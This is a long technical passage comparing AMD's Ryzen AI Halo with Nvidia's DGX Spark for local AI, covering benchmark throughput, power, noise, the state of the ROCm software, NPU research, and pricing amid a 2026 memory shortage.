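StorageReview reports total tokens per second for all users, and these totals must include the prompts as well as the answers. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so the Halo can generate at most 16 tokens per second for one user, but StorageReview reports 25. If half of those tokens belong to the prompt, the Halo generates the answer at 12.5 tokens per second, which is plausible.

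The same adjustment shows what each of 64 users would get from GPT-OSS 120B in the equal-length test:

Halo: 222 ÷ 2 ÷ 64 = 1.7 tokens per second

DGX Spark: 701 ÷ 2 ÷ 64 = 5.5 tokens per second

The Spark's answers would appear at about the speed people read, while the Halo's would be frustratingly slow.

### Why more users widen the gap

Batching processes several users' tokens together, so the GPU can read a parameter once and apply it to as many as 64 tokens. This adds a lot of arithmetic but little extra memory traffic. Because the two machines have similar memory bandwidth, the Spark's faster GPU helps more as the work depends more on arithmetic.

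Long prompts widen the gap further because processing them also depends on arithmetic speed. In the 8.8-fold case, each request's prompt was roughly eight times as long as its answer.

The Halo's software seems to have hurt its results, most likely because vLLM made poor use of AMD's GPU. In StorageReview's test of GPT-OSS 120B with long prompts, the Halo's total throughput peaked at 427 tokens per second with 32 requests and fell to 314 with 64. In Addison's test, the Halo processed a single 8,000-token prompt for the same model at about 750 tokens per second. The Spark's rate, by contrast, rose from about 1,850 with Addison's single prompt to 2,760 with StorageReview's 64 requests. StorageReview's totals include some generation, which lowers them, but that was true for both machines.

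These software results could soon be outdated. ServeTheHome says AMD's updates have made an older Max+ 395 mini-PC much faster than it was a year earlier. Nvidia's software keeps changing too. Ryan Shrout, an analyst whose research Signal65 publishes, argues in GamesBeat's *AMD launches new Ryzen processors and Ryzen AI Halo dev platform* that the real test is keeping up with new models and programs almost every week, and that Nvidia has a long head start.

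### Why 4-bit floating point produced a 13-fold gap

Four-bit floating point, or FP4, made Llama 3.1 8B faster on the Spark and slower on the Halo. These are StorageReview's totals for the equal-length test with 64 requests:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Halo, tokens/s | DGX Spark, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 407 | 1,330 |
| FP4 | 267 | 3,573 |

Smaller parameters and faster arithmetic both speed up the Spark, while the Halo has to convert the numbers before multiplying them. The conversion can be worthwhile with one user because the GPU spends less time reading from memory. With 64 users, the conversion and arithmetic matter more, and the Halo lost a third of its speed.

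The 13.4-fold gap therefore combines three effects. The Spark was already 3.3 times as fast as the Halo with the standard version, and FP4 sped up the Spark by a factor of 2.7 and slowed the Halo by a factor of 1.5. A Halo owner could avoid the slowdown by using the standard version, but the Spark running FP4 would still be nearly nine times as fast.

### Why long answers brought the machines level

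In the long-answer test with the standard Llama 3.1 8B, the Halo reached 235 tokens per second and the Spark 263. Memory bandwidth explains this result well.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so its cache takes up about 131 KB per token. Each conversation averages roughly 5,000 tokens over the course of the test. For 64 users, the GPU has to read:

64 users × 5,000 tokens × 131 KB ≈ 42 GB of cache

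Adding the 16 GB of parameters gives 58 GB per round, in which each user receives one token. The Halo completed about 3.3 rounds per second, which needs about 190 GB/s of bandwidth, and the Spark completed 3.7, which needs about 210 GB/s. Each figure is at least three quarters of that machine's theoretical maximum, so faster arithmetic could not have helped the Spark much.

Batching saves less in this case because the users share the model's parameters but each has a separate cache. Serving many users therefore doesn't automatically favour the Spark. A group using a dense model like this one to generate long reports from short instructions might see little difference between the two machines.

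### Images, video and ordinary computing

The Spark is clearly faster at generating images, which requires a lot of arithmetic. In its earlier review, Tom's Hardware measured just over 60 seconds per image with Flux.2 Klein 9B on the Spark, and four times as long on the Corsair machine with AMD's chip. The site repeated the test with the Halo in July and found the same large gap.

HotHardware tested image generation with two older models, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-schnell. The Halo was the slowest of the three machines it tested, but the times were close at 1024 by 1024 pixels, and the reviewer was happy with about three seconds per image. StorageReview measured 55 seconds per image on the Halo with Stable Diffusion XL in the Procyon benchmark. Image generators refine a picture in steps, and the two reviews probably used very different numbers of steps, so their times are not comparable.

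The Halo has the stronger CPU for many jobs. The leads below are over the DGX Spark:

| Job | Halo's lead in Addison's test | Halo's lead in StorageReview's test |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing files with 7-Zip | 39% | 11% |
| Decompressing files with 7-Zip | 85% | 38% |
| Compiling LLVM, a large software project | – | 14% less time |
| Encoding H.265 video on the CPU | 3.6 times as fast | – |

Using its dedicated video circuits, the Halo also encoded many simultaneous video streams 3.4 times as fast as the Spark. The Halo has two of these circuits and the Spark has one. In Geekbench, a general CPU test, Addison found the machines within 1 percent of each other, while Tom's Hardware gave the Halo a small lead.

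StorageReview found that the Spark's drive read large files nearly twice as fast as the Halo's, at 13.4 GB/s against 6.9 GB/s. At those rates, loading the 65 GB GPT-OSS 120B file would take about five seconds on the Spark and nine on the Halo. The Halo's drive responded sooner to small single requests, which are common in everyday use.

The site also compared the Halo with two HP computers that have the business version of the same processor. In Cinebench R23 with all cores, the Halo was 28 percent faster than the HP laptop but about as fast as the HP desktop. Running Phi, a small language model, the Halo began answering in half the time the HP desktop took, but then generated text 20 percent more slowly. The Halo therefore cools the chip well but isn't generally faster than other good desktops that use it.

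### Noise

HotHardware called the Halo silent when idle and measured 45 decibels 12 inches from the rear vents under load. Tom's Hardware could hear the fans even at idle and disliked their high-pitched whine. It also found the Halo significantly louder than the Dell during image generation.

Tom's Hardware measured at most 37.5 decibels from the Spark at 18 inches in its earlier review. Moving from 12 to 18 inches lowers a sound by about 3.5 decibels, so HotHardware's 12-inch result for the Halo corresponds to roughly 41.5 decibels at 18 inches. The rooms and workloads were different, but this supports the view that the Halo is louder.

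### Power

Addison's power results strongly favour Nvidia:

| State | Halo | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 31 W | 27 W |
| Running Gemma 4 12B | 196 W | 109 W |
| Running GPT-OSS 120B | 196 W | 53 W |

With GPT-OSS 120B, the Halo used 3.5 joules per token and the Spark used 0.9. The Spark's low figure suggests that it saves power while its arithmetic units wait for memory. The Halo stayed near its maximum power draw under any sustained load.

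The difference looks smaller in other measurements. The Halo drew 135 to 145 watts during HotHardware's tests, with peaks of about 150. On Linux, ServeTheHome recorded 11 to 13 watts at idle and peaks generally between 98 and 144 watts, though some went higher. The Halo has three power profiles, so the testers may have used different settings.

The Spark's 53 watts also looks low compared with the results of the earlier test by Tom's Hardware, which measured the energy needed to generate 4,096 tokens with a GPT-OSS model. With no prior context, the Spark and the Corsair machine with AMD's chip used almost the same energy per token. The Corsair drew about 112 watts. At the longest contexts, the Corsair used twice as much energy as the Spark because it took twice as long.

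The Spark is probably the more efficient machine, but the evidence for a fourfold advantage is weak. Even using Addison's figures, the electricity savings would be small. At eight hours a day, the 143-watt difference is about 420 kilowatt-hours a year, or $63 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The savings would take 11 years to cover the Spark's $700 higher price.

### Tokens per dollar

In July the Halo cost $3,999 and Nvidia's own DGX Spark cost $4,699, or 1.175 times as much. Multiplying the Halo's relative speeds from Addison by 1.175 gives its tokens per second per dollar compared with the Spark's. The last column instead uses the price of the Asus Ascent GX10, a cheaper GB10 machine at about $4,000, and assumes that the GX10 runs as fast as the Spark.

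| Model | Generation, Spark at $4,699 | Prompt processing, Spark at $4,699 | Generation, GB10 machine at $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.14 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1.25 | 0.47 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.28 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.14 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The Halo offers 12 to 28 percent more token generation per dollar than Nvidia's own machine, but its advantage over the Asus averages only about 1 percent. For prompt processing, the Spark is the better value even at Nvidia's higher price.

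The price comparison is less exact because the machines come with different amounts of storage. The Asus has a 1 TB drive at that price, while the Halo has 2 TB and Nvidia's Spark has 4 TB. Someone who keeps many large models would have to add the cost of a bigger drive to the price of either of the two cheaper machines.

AMD's January claim of 1.7 times the tokens per dollar with GPT-OSS 120B was based on a much cheaper Framework computer. The cheapest machines with the same chip still came close to that ratio. Addison lists the Bosgame M5 at $2,799 with the same processor, memory and drive size as the Halo. If it generates text as fast as the Halo, it produces about 1.63 times as many tokens per dollar as the $4,699 Spark. By this measure, the Halo's strongest competitors are other AMD computers.

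The newer version of the Halo is unlikely to deliver more tokens per dollar. *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495* (Lilly, 2026) gives its starting price as $7,299 with 192 GB of memory. According to Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026), ServeTheHome tested another computer with the new chip and found it only tied with a fast Max+ 395 machine in llama.cpp. Buyers pay for the ability to load bigger models. At equal speed, the new Halo would deliver 45 percent fewer tokens per dollar than the old one.

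### Which buyer each test describes

Addison recommends the Ryzen AI Halo for a single developer running one agent with caching, or for someone who wants local AI and a normal Windows computer in the same box. The results support this recommendation, as well as Addison's warning about long new prompts and many simultaneous agents, which is easy to miss beside the generation speeds.

HotHardware's reviewer would pick the Halo first for a home server running GPT-OSS 120B. That choice makes sense for one household, particularly if conversations stay in the cache. But the review wrongly calls the Halo the least expensive compact AI workstation with 128 GB of memory, since the Bosgame was $1,200 cheaper.

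Tom's Hardware argues that the Spark soon pays for itself for a working developer by reducing waiting time. Whether it does depends on how often the developer sends a long new prompt. At $50 an hour, the $700 price difference equals 14 hours of work. In Addison's tests, the Spark saved seven minutes on each cold 128,000-token prompt for GPT-OSS 120B, so it would make up the difference after about 120 such prompts. It saved only 0.6 seconds on a cached step, so making up the difference that way would take 84,000 steps.

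StorageReview recommends the Spark to people who need the most tokens per second or want to link several machines, and the Halo to those who need Windows or develop for AMD's ROCm platform. Its tests with 64 requests are the best guide for a small company whose staff would share one machine, but are less relevant to someone working alone. The Spark is clearly better for such a company in most cases.

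GB10 computers are much better suited to being linked together than Halos, though ServeTheHome expects very few owners of either machine to connect more than one. The site has about nine GB10 computers connected through their fast network ports and can run models with around a trillion parameters on them. Its reviewer could not see a good way to do the same with Halos.

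## The software: what runs on the GPU, what runs on the NPU, and what reviewers found missing

Software probably explains several odd results in the Halo's tests, such as prompt processing at a quarter of the GPU's rated speed. It also determines whether a program can use the NPU, because AMD's GPU and NPU need different software.

### From a question to the hardware

Several layers of software connect a chat window to the chip. When a model runs on the GPU through llama.cpp, the steps are:

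1. The application adds the user's question to the earlier conversation and passes the text to an inference engine, the program that loads the model and does its calculations. Here the engine is llama.cpp.
2. The engine splits the text into tokens and works through the model's layers in order.
3. For each operation in a layer, the engine calls a kernel, a small program written for the GPU. llama.cpp has one set of kernels for ROCm and another for Vulkan.
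4. ROCm or Vulkan hands the kernels to the GPU driver, which queues them and gives the GPU access to the right parts of memory.
5. The GPU runs the kernels. The engine uses the result to choose a token, then goes through the layers again for the next one.

Vulkan comes with ordinary graphics drivers and works on most recent GPUs. ROCm works only on AMD's, but it also supports PyTorch, the library in which researchers write many AI models. Other engines take different routes:

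| Engine | Typical use | Route on an AMD PC |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | One person running a quantised model | Vulkan or ROCm to the GPU |
| vLLM | One computer serving many users | PyTorch and ROCm to the GPU |
| ONNX Runtime | Applications that must run on several makers' chips | ROCm to the GPU, or AMD's NPU software to the NPU |

ROCm doesn't support the NPU. A PyTorch program on an HX 475 laptop runs on the GPU, so it doesn't benefit from the NPU's 60 TOPS.

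### Why the NPU needs its own software

A GPU makes many decisions about its work while a program runs. For the NPU, a compiler must make most of these decisions in advance, within the chip's fixed arrangement of memories, according to *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (2026), a dissertation on programming such chips. GPU kernels therefore can't be used on the NPU, and a newly released model may need conversion and new NPU code before it runs there.

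AMD has started to combine its GPU and NPU software. In October it released the first version of ROCm HRX Loom, a set of tools for compiling and running AI programs. Version 0.2, released in November, can produce code for the CPU, GPU and NPU and has common rules for sharing memory among them, according to 华商网's *AMD ROCm HRX Loom 0.2正式发布* (2026). So far it is a tool for programmers to experiment with, and most applications still use separate software for the GPU and NPU.

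### What uses the NPU today

The main users of the NPU are features of Windows itself, such as Recall, live translated captions and the background blur in video calls.

Language models are a newer use. Lemonade, a free program that AMD supports heavily, lets users choose models and inference engines in one window. It can run a model on the GPU through llama.cpp or on the NPU through FastFlowLM, an engine written for AMD's NPUs. Models have to be prepared for the NPU before they can run on it, so users have far fewer to choose from than with llama.cpp.

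AMD put the NPU's 60 TOPS rating at the top of its January announcement but named no individual program that uses the NPU. The only software it named, ComfyUI and PyTorch, runs on the GPU through ROCm.

### Research on running language models on the NPU

The best argument for using the NPU is that it saves energy. *TileFuse* measured the current that computers drew from a laboratory power supply while Llama 3 8B processed a 4,096-token prompt. Moving the large multiplications from the GPU to the NPU, while leaving the other operations on the GPU, cut the energy used by 64.6 percent on a Ryzen AI 7 350 and by 52.8 percent on a Ryzen AI 9 HX 370.

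The NPU version was also clearly faster on the 350, but the times were closer on the HX 370. The HX 370 has the same size of NPU as the 350 but twice as many GPU compute units (16 rather than eight), so there was less speed to gain from using the NPU. There is even less to gain on a Max+ 395, whose GPU has 40 units. This fits the calculation by Jun and colleagues that adding the NPU could make that chip at most 1.25 times as fast.

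The attention test by Wang and colleagues, also on an HX 370, showed a much bigger energy advantage. Besides its 6.5-fold lead over the GPU, the NPU did 31.5 times as much work per joule as the CPU. The *TileFuse* figure for the NPU's lead over the GPU is only:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.528) = 2.1 times

Wang and colleagues tested attention alone and used a software tool to measure the power drawn by the processor doing the work. The *TileFuse* figure covers all of prompt processing and the power drawn by the whole system, so it is a better guide to what a laptop owner might save.

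Even that saving applies only while the model processes the prompt. If that stage used half the energy of a conversation on the HX 370, moving it to the NPU would save about 26 percent overall. Someone who summarises long documents would benefit more than someone who asks short questions and gets long answers.

### What AMD promised for ROCm in January

At CES, AMD announced four software changes:

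- ROCm 7.2 would work on both Windows and Linux and support every Ryzen AI 400 chip.
- ComfyUI, the image and video generator, would include ROCm in its own download.
- Windows users could get new versions of PyTorch through AMD's software.
- The Adrenalin AI Bundle, an optional part of AMD's graphics driver package, would install PyTorch and popular programs for chat and image generation in one go.

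AMD had already released a preview of PyTorch on Windows for its Ryzen AI 300 and Max chips in 2025, according to Wccftech's *ROCm 6.4.4*.

ROCm 7.2 came out on time, but it was less unified across Windows and Linux than the announcement suggested. Notebookcheck's *AMD ROCm 7.2 brings AI training and inferencing to all* (2026) describes a common release for both systems, with the Windows version tied to graphics driver 26.1.1. However, AMD's *ROCm 7.2.0 release notes* (2026), dated 21 January, apply only to Linux.

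The promise to support every Ryzen AI 400 chip also seems to have been premature. AMD's *ROCm 7.14*, which covers a summer release, lists the Ryzen AI 5 435 and 430, two of the cheapest chips in the series, as additions on both Ubuntu and Windows.

For part of the year, ROCm had two current series of releases. According to AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 7.13.0 release notes* (2026), versions 7.0 to 7.2 were for normal use, while 7.9 to 7.13 were previews of a new system for building the software. A user who installed the highest-numbered version in May would have got a preview. Version 7.14 moved the new system into normal use.

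### ROCm in late 2026

ROCm 10.0 followed at the end of August, according to Gibson (2026), in *AMD ROCm 10 adds AI-native developer experience*. Windows and Linux now get the same version at the same time, and AMD plans a new one about every six weeks. The current version is 10.2.0, released on 18 November. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026) list all the Ryzen AI 400 and Max+ chips, but the software available for them varies:

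| Software | Windows, all these chips | Linux: HX 475, HX 470, 465, 450 | Linux: 445, 435, 430 | Linux: Max+ 395, 392, 388 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM 0.32 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| ONNX Runtime 1.29 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SGLang, JAX and TensorFlow | No | No | No | No |

SGLang, like vLLM, is an engine for serving many users, and JAX and TensorFlow are alternatives to PyTorch. AMD lists all three for the older Ryzen 200 laptop chips, so by AMD's list a cheaper laptop has wider support than a $3,999 Halo. AMD warns that the list is a general overview and that actual support may vary by chip. llama.cpp, a separate project, isn't on the list but runs on both Windows and Linux.

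ROCm needs code compiled for each GPU design, and in the notes AMD gives the 445, 435 and 430 a different identifier from the Krackan Point chips in the 300 series. This casts doubt on ServeTheHome's description of them as the same silicon. The 450 has the same identifier as Krackan Point, which counts against the site's suspicion that it is a cut-down Strix Point.

AMD lists two faults in 10.2.0 that affect these chips. ComfyUI may run more slowly on the Max+ chips with one method of calculating attention, which users can avoid by choosing another method. The more serious fault occurs in WSL2, the part of Windows that runs Linux programs, where PyTorch and llama.cpp may crash with a memory error on all Ryzen AI 400 and Max+ chips. AMD advises going back to 10.1.0 or trying an unfinished build of 10.3.0.

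WSL2 is the obvious way to run vLLM on a Windows computer. Because of that crash, someone who needs vLLM has to keep the older version of ROCm, risk using the unfinished one, or restart the machine in Linux.

AMD's *ROCm 10.0* announces support for Unsloth, which is useful for Max+ owners. Unsloth is a program for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model extra training on the user's own examples. It can use a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it needs far less memory than training the whole model. The release also adds Hyperloom, a system of AI agents that speeds up models automatically, but this is less relevant to PC owners because AMD lists only three data-centre GPUs for it.

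### The Halo's Developer Center and playbooks

The Halo's main control program, the Ryzen AI Developer Center, opens whenever the machine starts. It updates drivers and programs. On the Linux version, it also lets the owner change the GPU's share of memory with a slider.

AMD (2026) describes the Linux version as "AI first, Linux second", meaning people should be able to use it without knowing much about Linux. If users break something while experimenting, the Developer Center can return the machine to AMD's last update or to its factory state. This is useful on a computer meant for trying new software, where one wrong package can stop several programs from working.

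According to HotHardware, the Windows version comes with Lemonade, PyTorch, ComfyUI and LM Studio, which also runs language models. Its memory settings are less convenient than those on Linux because Windows reserves a fixed amount of memory for the GPU (64 GB on the review machine), and changing that amount requires a restart.

AMD's playbooks are step-by-step guides to jobs such as generating images or setting up an AI agent. They are free online and work on other computers with a compatible Strix Halo chip.

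AMD Sync lets someone use the Halo from another computer, for example to write code on a laptop while the Halo runs the model. It works from Windows and Linux, but it didn't work from a Mac when Tom's Hardware reviewed the Halo in July.

AMD has kept the Linux version fairly up to date. Its September update brought ROCm 10.0 and moved the system from Linux 6.18 to 7.2, according to kernelcast's *AMD Ryzen AI Developer Platform salta a ROCm 10.0 y Linux 7.2* (2026).

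### Problems that reviewers found

The reviewer at Tom's Hardware liked Lemonade best. It was quick to set up with Qwen 3.6 35B and llama.cpp, and ran about as fast as llama.cpp on its own. Problems began with changes to the other preinstalled programs.

ComfyUI was the worst case. AMD had apparently installed it in a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs. The container makes updates easier but hides the folder where users normally put new image models. ComfyUI could also look for models in a second folder, but only an administrator could write to it. The ComfyUI playbook didn't say where it was, although the Halo's general user guide did.

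The vLLM playbook also left out the location of the script that AMD tells users to edit to switch models. The reviewer found the script by luck. The Developer Center listed the models on the machine but couldn't open the folders that held them.

An experienced Linux user could solve all of these problems in an afternoon. The problems are more serious for beginners, who are the most likely to pay extra for a preconfigured machine. What beginners learn may also be of limited use elsewhere, because AMD's version of ComfyUI is arranged differently from the standard one.

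HotHardware tested the Windows version and listed "ROCm on Windows Needs Refinement" among its drawbacks. AMD has since improved ROCm on Windows, but the work isn't finished:

| Problem reported in July | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ROCm on Windows needed refinement | Partly fixed: same releases as Linux since August, but PyTorch is still the only framework AMD lists |
| Windows reserves a fixed share of memory for the GPU | No confirmed change |
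| Playbooks left out folder and script locations | No confirmed correction |
| Users couldn't easily add models to the preinstalled ComfyUI | No confirmed fix |
| AMD Sync didn't support Macs | No confirmed support |

One of the Windows improvements fixed incorrect results that programs could get when the GPU made certain updates to memory it shares with the CPU, according to AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026). In August, AMD still supplied ROCm for Windows as an archive that developers had to unpack themselves, but promised installers later in the year.

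### Project Zenith

Microsoft announced Project Zenith on 4 September to try to make Windows easier for developers to set up. AMD made it available in November on the newer Halo with 192 GB of memory. HardverFokusz.hu's *Elérhető az AMD Ryzen AI Halo fejlesztői platform* (2026) reports that owners of the earlier Halo can upgrade too.

According to *Microsoft Project Zenith stiže na AMD Ryzen AI Halo sa 192GB* (2026), Project Zenith is ordinary Windows 11 with developer tools already installed, among them Python, the code editor Visual Studio Code, GitHub's coding assistant and WSL. It also changes a few small settings that programmers often change themselves, such as showing file extensions. A developer could set up most of this by hand, so Zenith mainly saves time on the first day. Andreadis (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Zenith is a custom Windows 11 for AI developers*, presents it as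 a special build of Windows, which makes the change sound bigger than it is.

Microsoft requires Project Zenith machines to have at least 64 GiB of unified memory and 250 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and intends them to run local models with more than 30 billion parameters, according to Hardware Compass' *Bemutatkozott a Project Zenith fejlesztői platform* (2026). The Halo just qualifies with 256 GB/s, while Ryzen AI 400 laptops fall far short at about 137 GB/s. At the minimum bandwidth, a dense model with 30 billion parameters in a typical 4-bit file could generate at most 13 or 14 tokens per second, which is fast enough to read comfortably but slow for a coding agent.

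With Zenith, Microsoft set a minimum for the memory the GPU uses, which is much closer to what large language models need than the earlier Copilot+ minimum for the NPU.

Zenith doesn't fix the gaps in ROCm. It includes WSL, and eight days after Zenith reached the Halo, AMD released the version of ROCm that can crash in WSL.

### Nvidia's CUDA against AMD's open software

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for running general calculations on its GPUs. Its biggest advantage is that many programmers already use it. New AI programs often support CUDA first, and someone who hits an error is more likely to find that another user has solved it. Tom's Hardware judged Nvidia's documentation better than AMD's and found that a wider range of applications supported Nvidia's machine.

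AMD reduces this disadvantage by imitating parts of CUDA. PyTorch for ROCm keeps Nvidia's names for many functions, so a program written for an Nvidia GPU can often run unchanged. Nvidia's names can also appear in error messages, so the WSL2 crash on AMD chips can produce a "CUDA error" message. Programs that use Nvidia's kernels directly still need conversion.

Some of the remaining gaps hardly matter on a small computer like the Halo, which has only one GPU. For example, AMD says it is still trying to match NCCL and NVSHMEM, two Nvidia libraries that coordinate work across many GPUs.

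AMD's main argument is that everything on the Linux Halo, from the inference engine down to the drivers, is open source. Volunteers can therefore add support for chips that AMD doesn't list, and users can try a fix before its official release, as with the WSL2 crash. But source code is little help to a beginner who can't find a folder, and Nvidia's better documentation probably saves that person more time.

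AMD's other argument for the Halo is that it runs Windows, while Nvidia's DGX Spark runs Linux. The Halo can therefore run Office and Windows games as well as a local model. But AMD's AI software is most complete on Linux, so a buyer who chooses the Halo for Windows gets the weaker version of ROCm. This matters little to someone who only needs Lemonade, LM Studio or PyTorch. The Windows advantage mostly disappears for someone who needs vLLM every day, because they would be comparing two Linux computers, and Nvidia's software is ahead on Linux.

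## What reached buyers: dates, prices and sales

AMD promised in January to release the Ryzen AI Halo in the second quarter of 2026, but it reached shops on 6 July, about a week late. Buyers had more reason to worry about the price than the delay, because a worldwide memory shortage made computers with 128 GB of memory much more expensive during the year. By October, Nvidia was charging 74 percent more for a DGX Spark than at its launch.

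### Delivery dates

AMD set the Halo's price at $3,999 in May and planned to take orders from June. Lilly's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Dev Kits Hit Retail With 128GB RAM* describes two listings at the US computer retailer Micro Center, one with Windows 11 Pro and one with Linux, at the same price. Buyers chose a store and could expect to collect the machine by 10 July. AMD (2026) announced on 6 July that the Halo was "now shipping" and named Micro Center as its first launch partner.

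| Product | AMD's promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 400 laptops | First systems in January, more in the first quarter | On the market, but the month of first sale is unconfirmed |
| Ryzen AI 400 desktops | Second quarter, from makers including HP and Lenovo | First sale unconfirmed |
| Computers with the Max+ 392 and 388 | From the first quarter | First sale unconfirmed |
| Halo with 128 GB | Second quarter | Orders from June, in shops on 6 July |
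| Halo with 192 GB | Third quarter (promised in May) | Introduced on 12 October |

Finished Ryzen AI 400 laptops exist. AMD tested an HP EliteBook with the HX PRO 470 in February, and reviewers have since tested ASUS and Dell models. These tests don't show whether anyone could buy one of the laptops in January.

There is less evidence for the other two groups. AMD (2026) lists the Halo among the highlights of its second-quarter results, but not the Ryzen AI 400 desktops or any computer with a Max+ 392 or 388. Such lists are selective, so the omission doesn't show that these products were late.

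### Why memory became so expensive

Memory manufacturers make their chips on silicon discs called wafers. They can use the same wafers for ordinary computer memory or for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that supply data to AI processors in data centres. Every wafer used for HBM leaves less memory for PCs. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Gorgon Halo pushes on-device AI memory to 192GB* notes that the memory in a Halo, a DGX Spark or an AI laptop competes with HBM for wafers.

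The memory shortage affects AMD's PC business, and AMD also adds to it because its data-centre GPUs use HBM. Sales of those GPUs are growing much faster than its PC sales.

HP told investors in February that memory made up about 35 percent of the cost of building a PC, up from 15 to 18 percent a quarter earlier. If the other parts cost the same as before, a PC that used to cost $100 to build changed as follows:

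Before: $15–18 for memory + $82–85 for everything else = $100

After: $44–46 for memory + $82–85 for everything else = $126–131

The memory would then cost about 2.5 to 3 times as much as before, and the whole PC would cost 26 to 31 percent more. HP's figure is an average across its PCs. A computer with 128 GB has four times the memory of a well-equipped 32 GB laptop, so the same increase in memory prices adds far more to its cost.

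Prices are unlikely to fall soon. The three big memory makers are building new factories, but Tom's Hardware reports that none will reach volume production before late 2027. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which owns the memory maker SK hynix, expects the shortage to last through 2030. His forecast deserves some caution because memory makers benefit when customers expect high prices. The factory dates are better evidence, and they suggest at least another year of tight supply.

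### The Halo against cheaper computers and DGX Spark

Nvidia originally said DGX Spark systems would start at $3,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*, but its own model went on sale in October 2025 at $3,999. In its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026), Nvidia blamed memory supply for an increase to $4,699 and confirmed that the hardware was unchanged. Some other shops kept listing the machine at $3,999 for a while.

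The next increase was larger. 李, in *英伟达推出64GB版DGX Spark，内存砍半*, reports that on 2 October Nvidia raised the price of the 128 GB machine to $6,950 and announced a 64 GB version from $4,999, which other manufacturers would sell from 23 October. The 64 GB version's starting price was $1,000 more than the 128 GB machine had cost a year earlier. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, describes the smaller version as otherwise identical.

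The table sets these prices beside those of AMD machines with the Max+ 395:

| Date | Computer with 128 GB | Price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | DGX Spark | $3,999 |
| Early January 2026 | Framework Desktop, base price | $1,999 |
| 12 January 2026 | Framework Desktop, base price | $2,459 |
| February 2026 | DGX Spark | $4,699 |
| July 2026 | Bosgame M5 | $2,799 |
| July 2026 | Ryzen AI Halo | $3,999 |
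| October 2026 | DGX Spark | $6,950 |

AMD set the Halo's price after Nvidia raised the Spark's in February, so it could charge what the Spark had cost at launch and still undercut Nvidia by $700. But the Halo looks expensive compared with other AMD machines. The similarly equipped Bosgame cost $1,200 less in July.

The Halo's preinstalled software and support may be worth the extra $1,200 to a company whose developers would otherwise spend several days setting up machines. Someone who only wants to run LM Studio at home gets little for the extra money.

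The Halo's July price was 42 percent below the Spark's new price as of October. That comparison overstates AMD's price advantage if the Halo's price has also risen, which would not be surprising given the cost of memory. A buyer in December would need to compare current prices before relying on value calculations from the summer.

### The 192 GB Halo and the Max PRO 400 chips

AMD announced the Ryzen AI Max PRO 400 series in May, with a new Halo to follow in the third quarter. Eng (2026), in *Meet the Next AMD Ryzen™ AI Halo*, introduced that machine on 12 October. StorageReview's *AMD Expands Local AI PC Portfolio with Ryzen AI Halo Developer Platform* gives these specifications for the three chips:

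| Model | CPU cores | Base / boost clock | GPU compute units | NPU rating | Maximum memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 | 16 | 3.1 / 5.2 GHz | 40 | 55 TOPS | 192 GB |
| Ryzen AI Max PRO 490 | 12 | 3.2 / 5.0 GHz | 32 | 50 TOPS | 192 GB |
| Ryzen AI Max PRO 485 | 8 | 3.6 / 5.0 GHz | 32 | 50 TOPS | 192 GB |

The PRO 490 and 485 have 32 GPU units, while the Max+ 392 and 388 from January have 40, so the higher model numbers are misleading for anyone who wants to run language models. AMD said ASUS, HP and Lenovo would sell computers with the new chips from the third quarter.

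The new Halo uses the PRO 495, whose CPU clocks are only 0.1 GHz higher than the 395's. The PRO 495's memory bandwidth is 273 GB/s, the same as the X100's, so models that fit on both Halos should generate text at most 7 percent faster on the new one. Ryan Shrout, the analyst quoted by GamesBeat, said the CPU and GPU changes were small and the extra memory was the improvement that mattered.

AMD lets the GPU use up to 160 GB of the 192 GB. This makes the old claim about models with 200 billion parameters much more realistic, because a typical 4-bit file of about 118 GB leaves more than 40 GB for a long conversation. AMD's new limit of 300 billion parameters again assumes exactly 4 bits per parameter. At 4.7 bits, such a model takes up 176 GB, more than the GPU can use.

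The new machine costs $7,299, according to Lilly, or 83 percent more than the first Halo's launch price for 50 percent more memory. Dividing each price by the memory gives:

| Computer | Price | Per GB of memory | Per GB available to the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo, 128 GB (July) | $3,999 | $31.24 | $41.66, with the 96 GB limit in Windows |
| Halo, 192 GB (October) | $7,299 | $38.02 | $45.62, with 160 GB |

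The price per gigabyte rose 22 percent, but the price per gigabyte of memory that the GPU can use under Windows rose only 10 percent. The machine with 64 GB more memory costs $3,300 more, or about $52 for each extra gigabyte. Part of that difference pays for the new processor, and part probably reflects the rise in memory prices between July and October.

The new Halo looks better against Nvidia's October prices. It costs $349 more than the 128 GB DGX Spark and has 64 GB more memory. Nvidia's alternative is to connect two 64 GB Sparks, which together cost at least $9,998 and, according to Nvidia, can run models with up to 200 billion parameters. The pair has two GPUs, and in Nvidia's test it ran Qwen 3.8 27B up to 1.7 times as fast as one machine. The Halo is the cheaper way to load a very large model, but the pair of Sparks may be worth more to someone who needs speed.

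### Does a Halo pay for itself?

AMD says that a developer who moves work from the cloud to a 128 GB Halo can recover its price in six months. Mujtaba, in *AMD Claims Leadership Tokens/$ With Its Ryzen AI Halo Dev Platform*, lists the assumptions:

- The Halo costs $3,999, plus $16.20 a month for electricity at a constant 150 watts.
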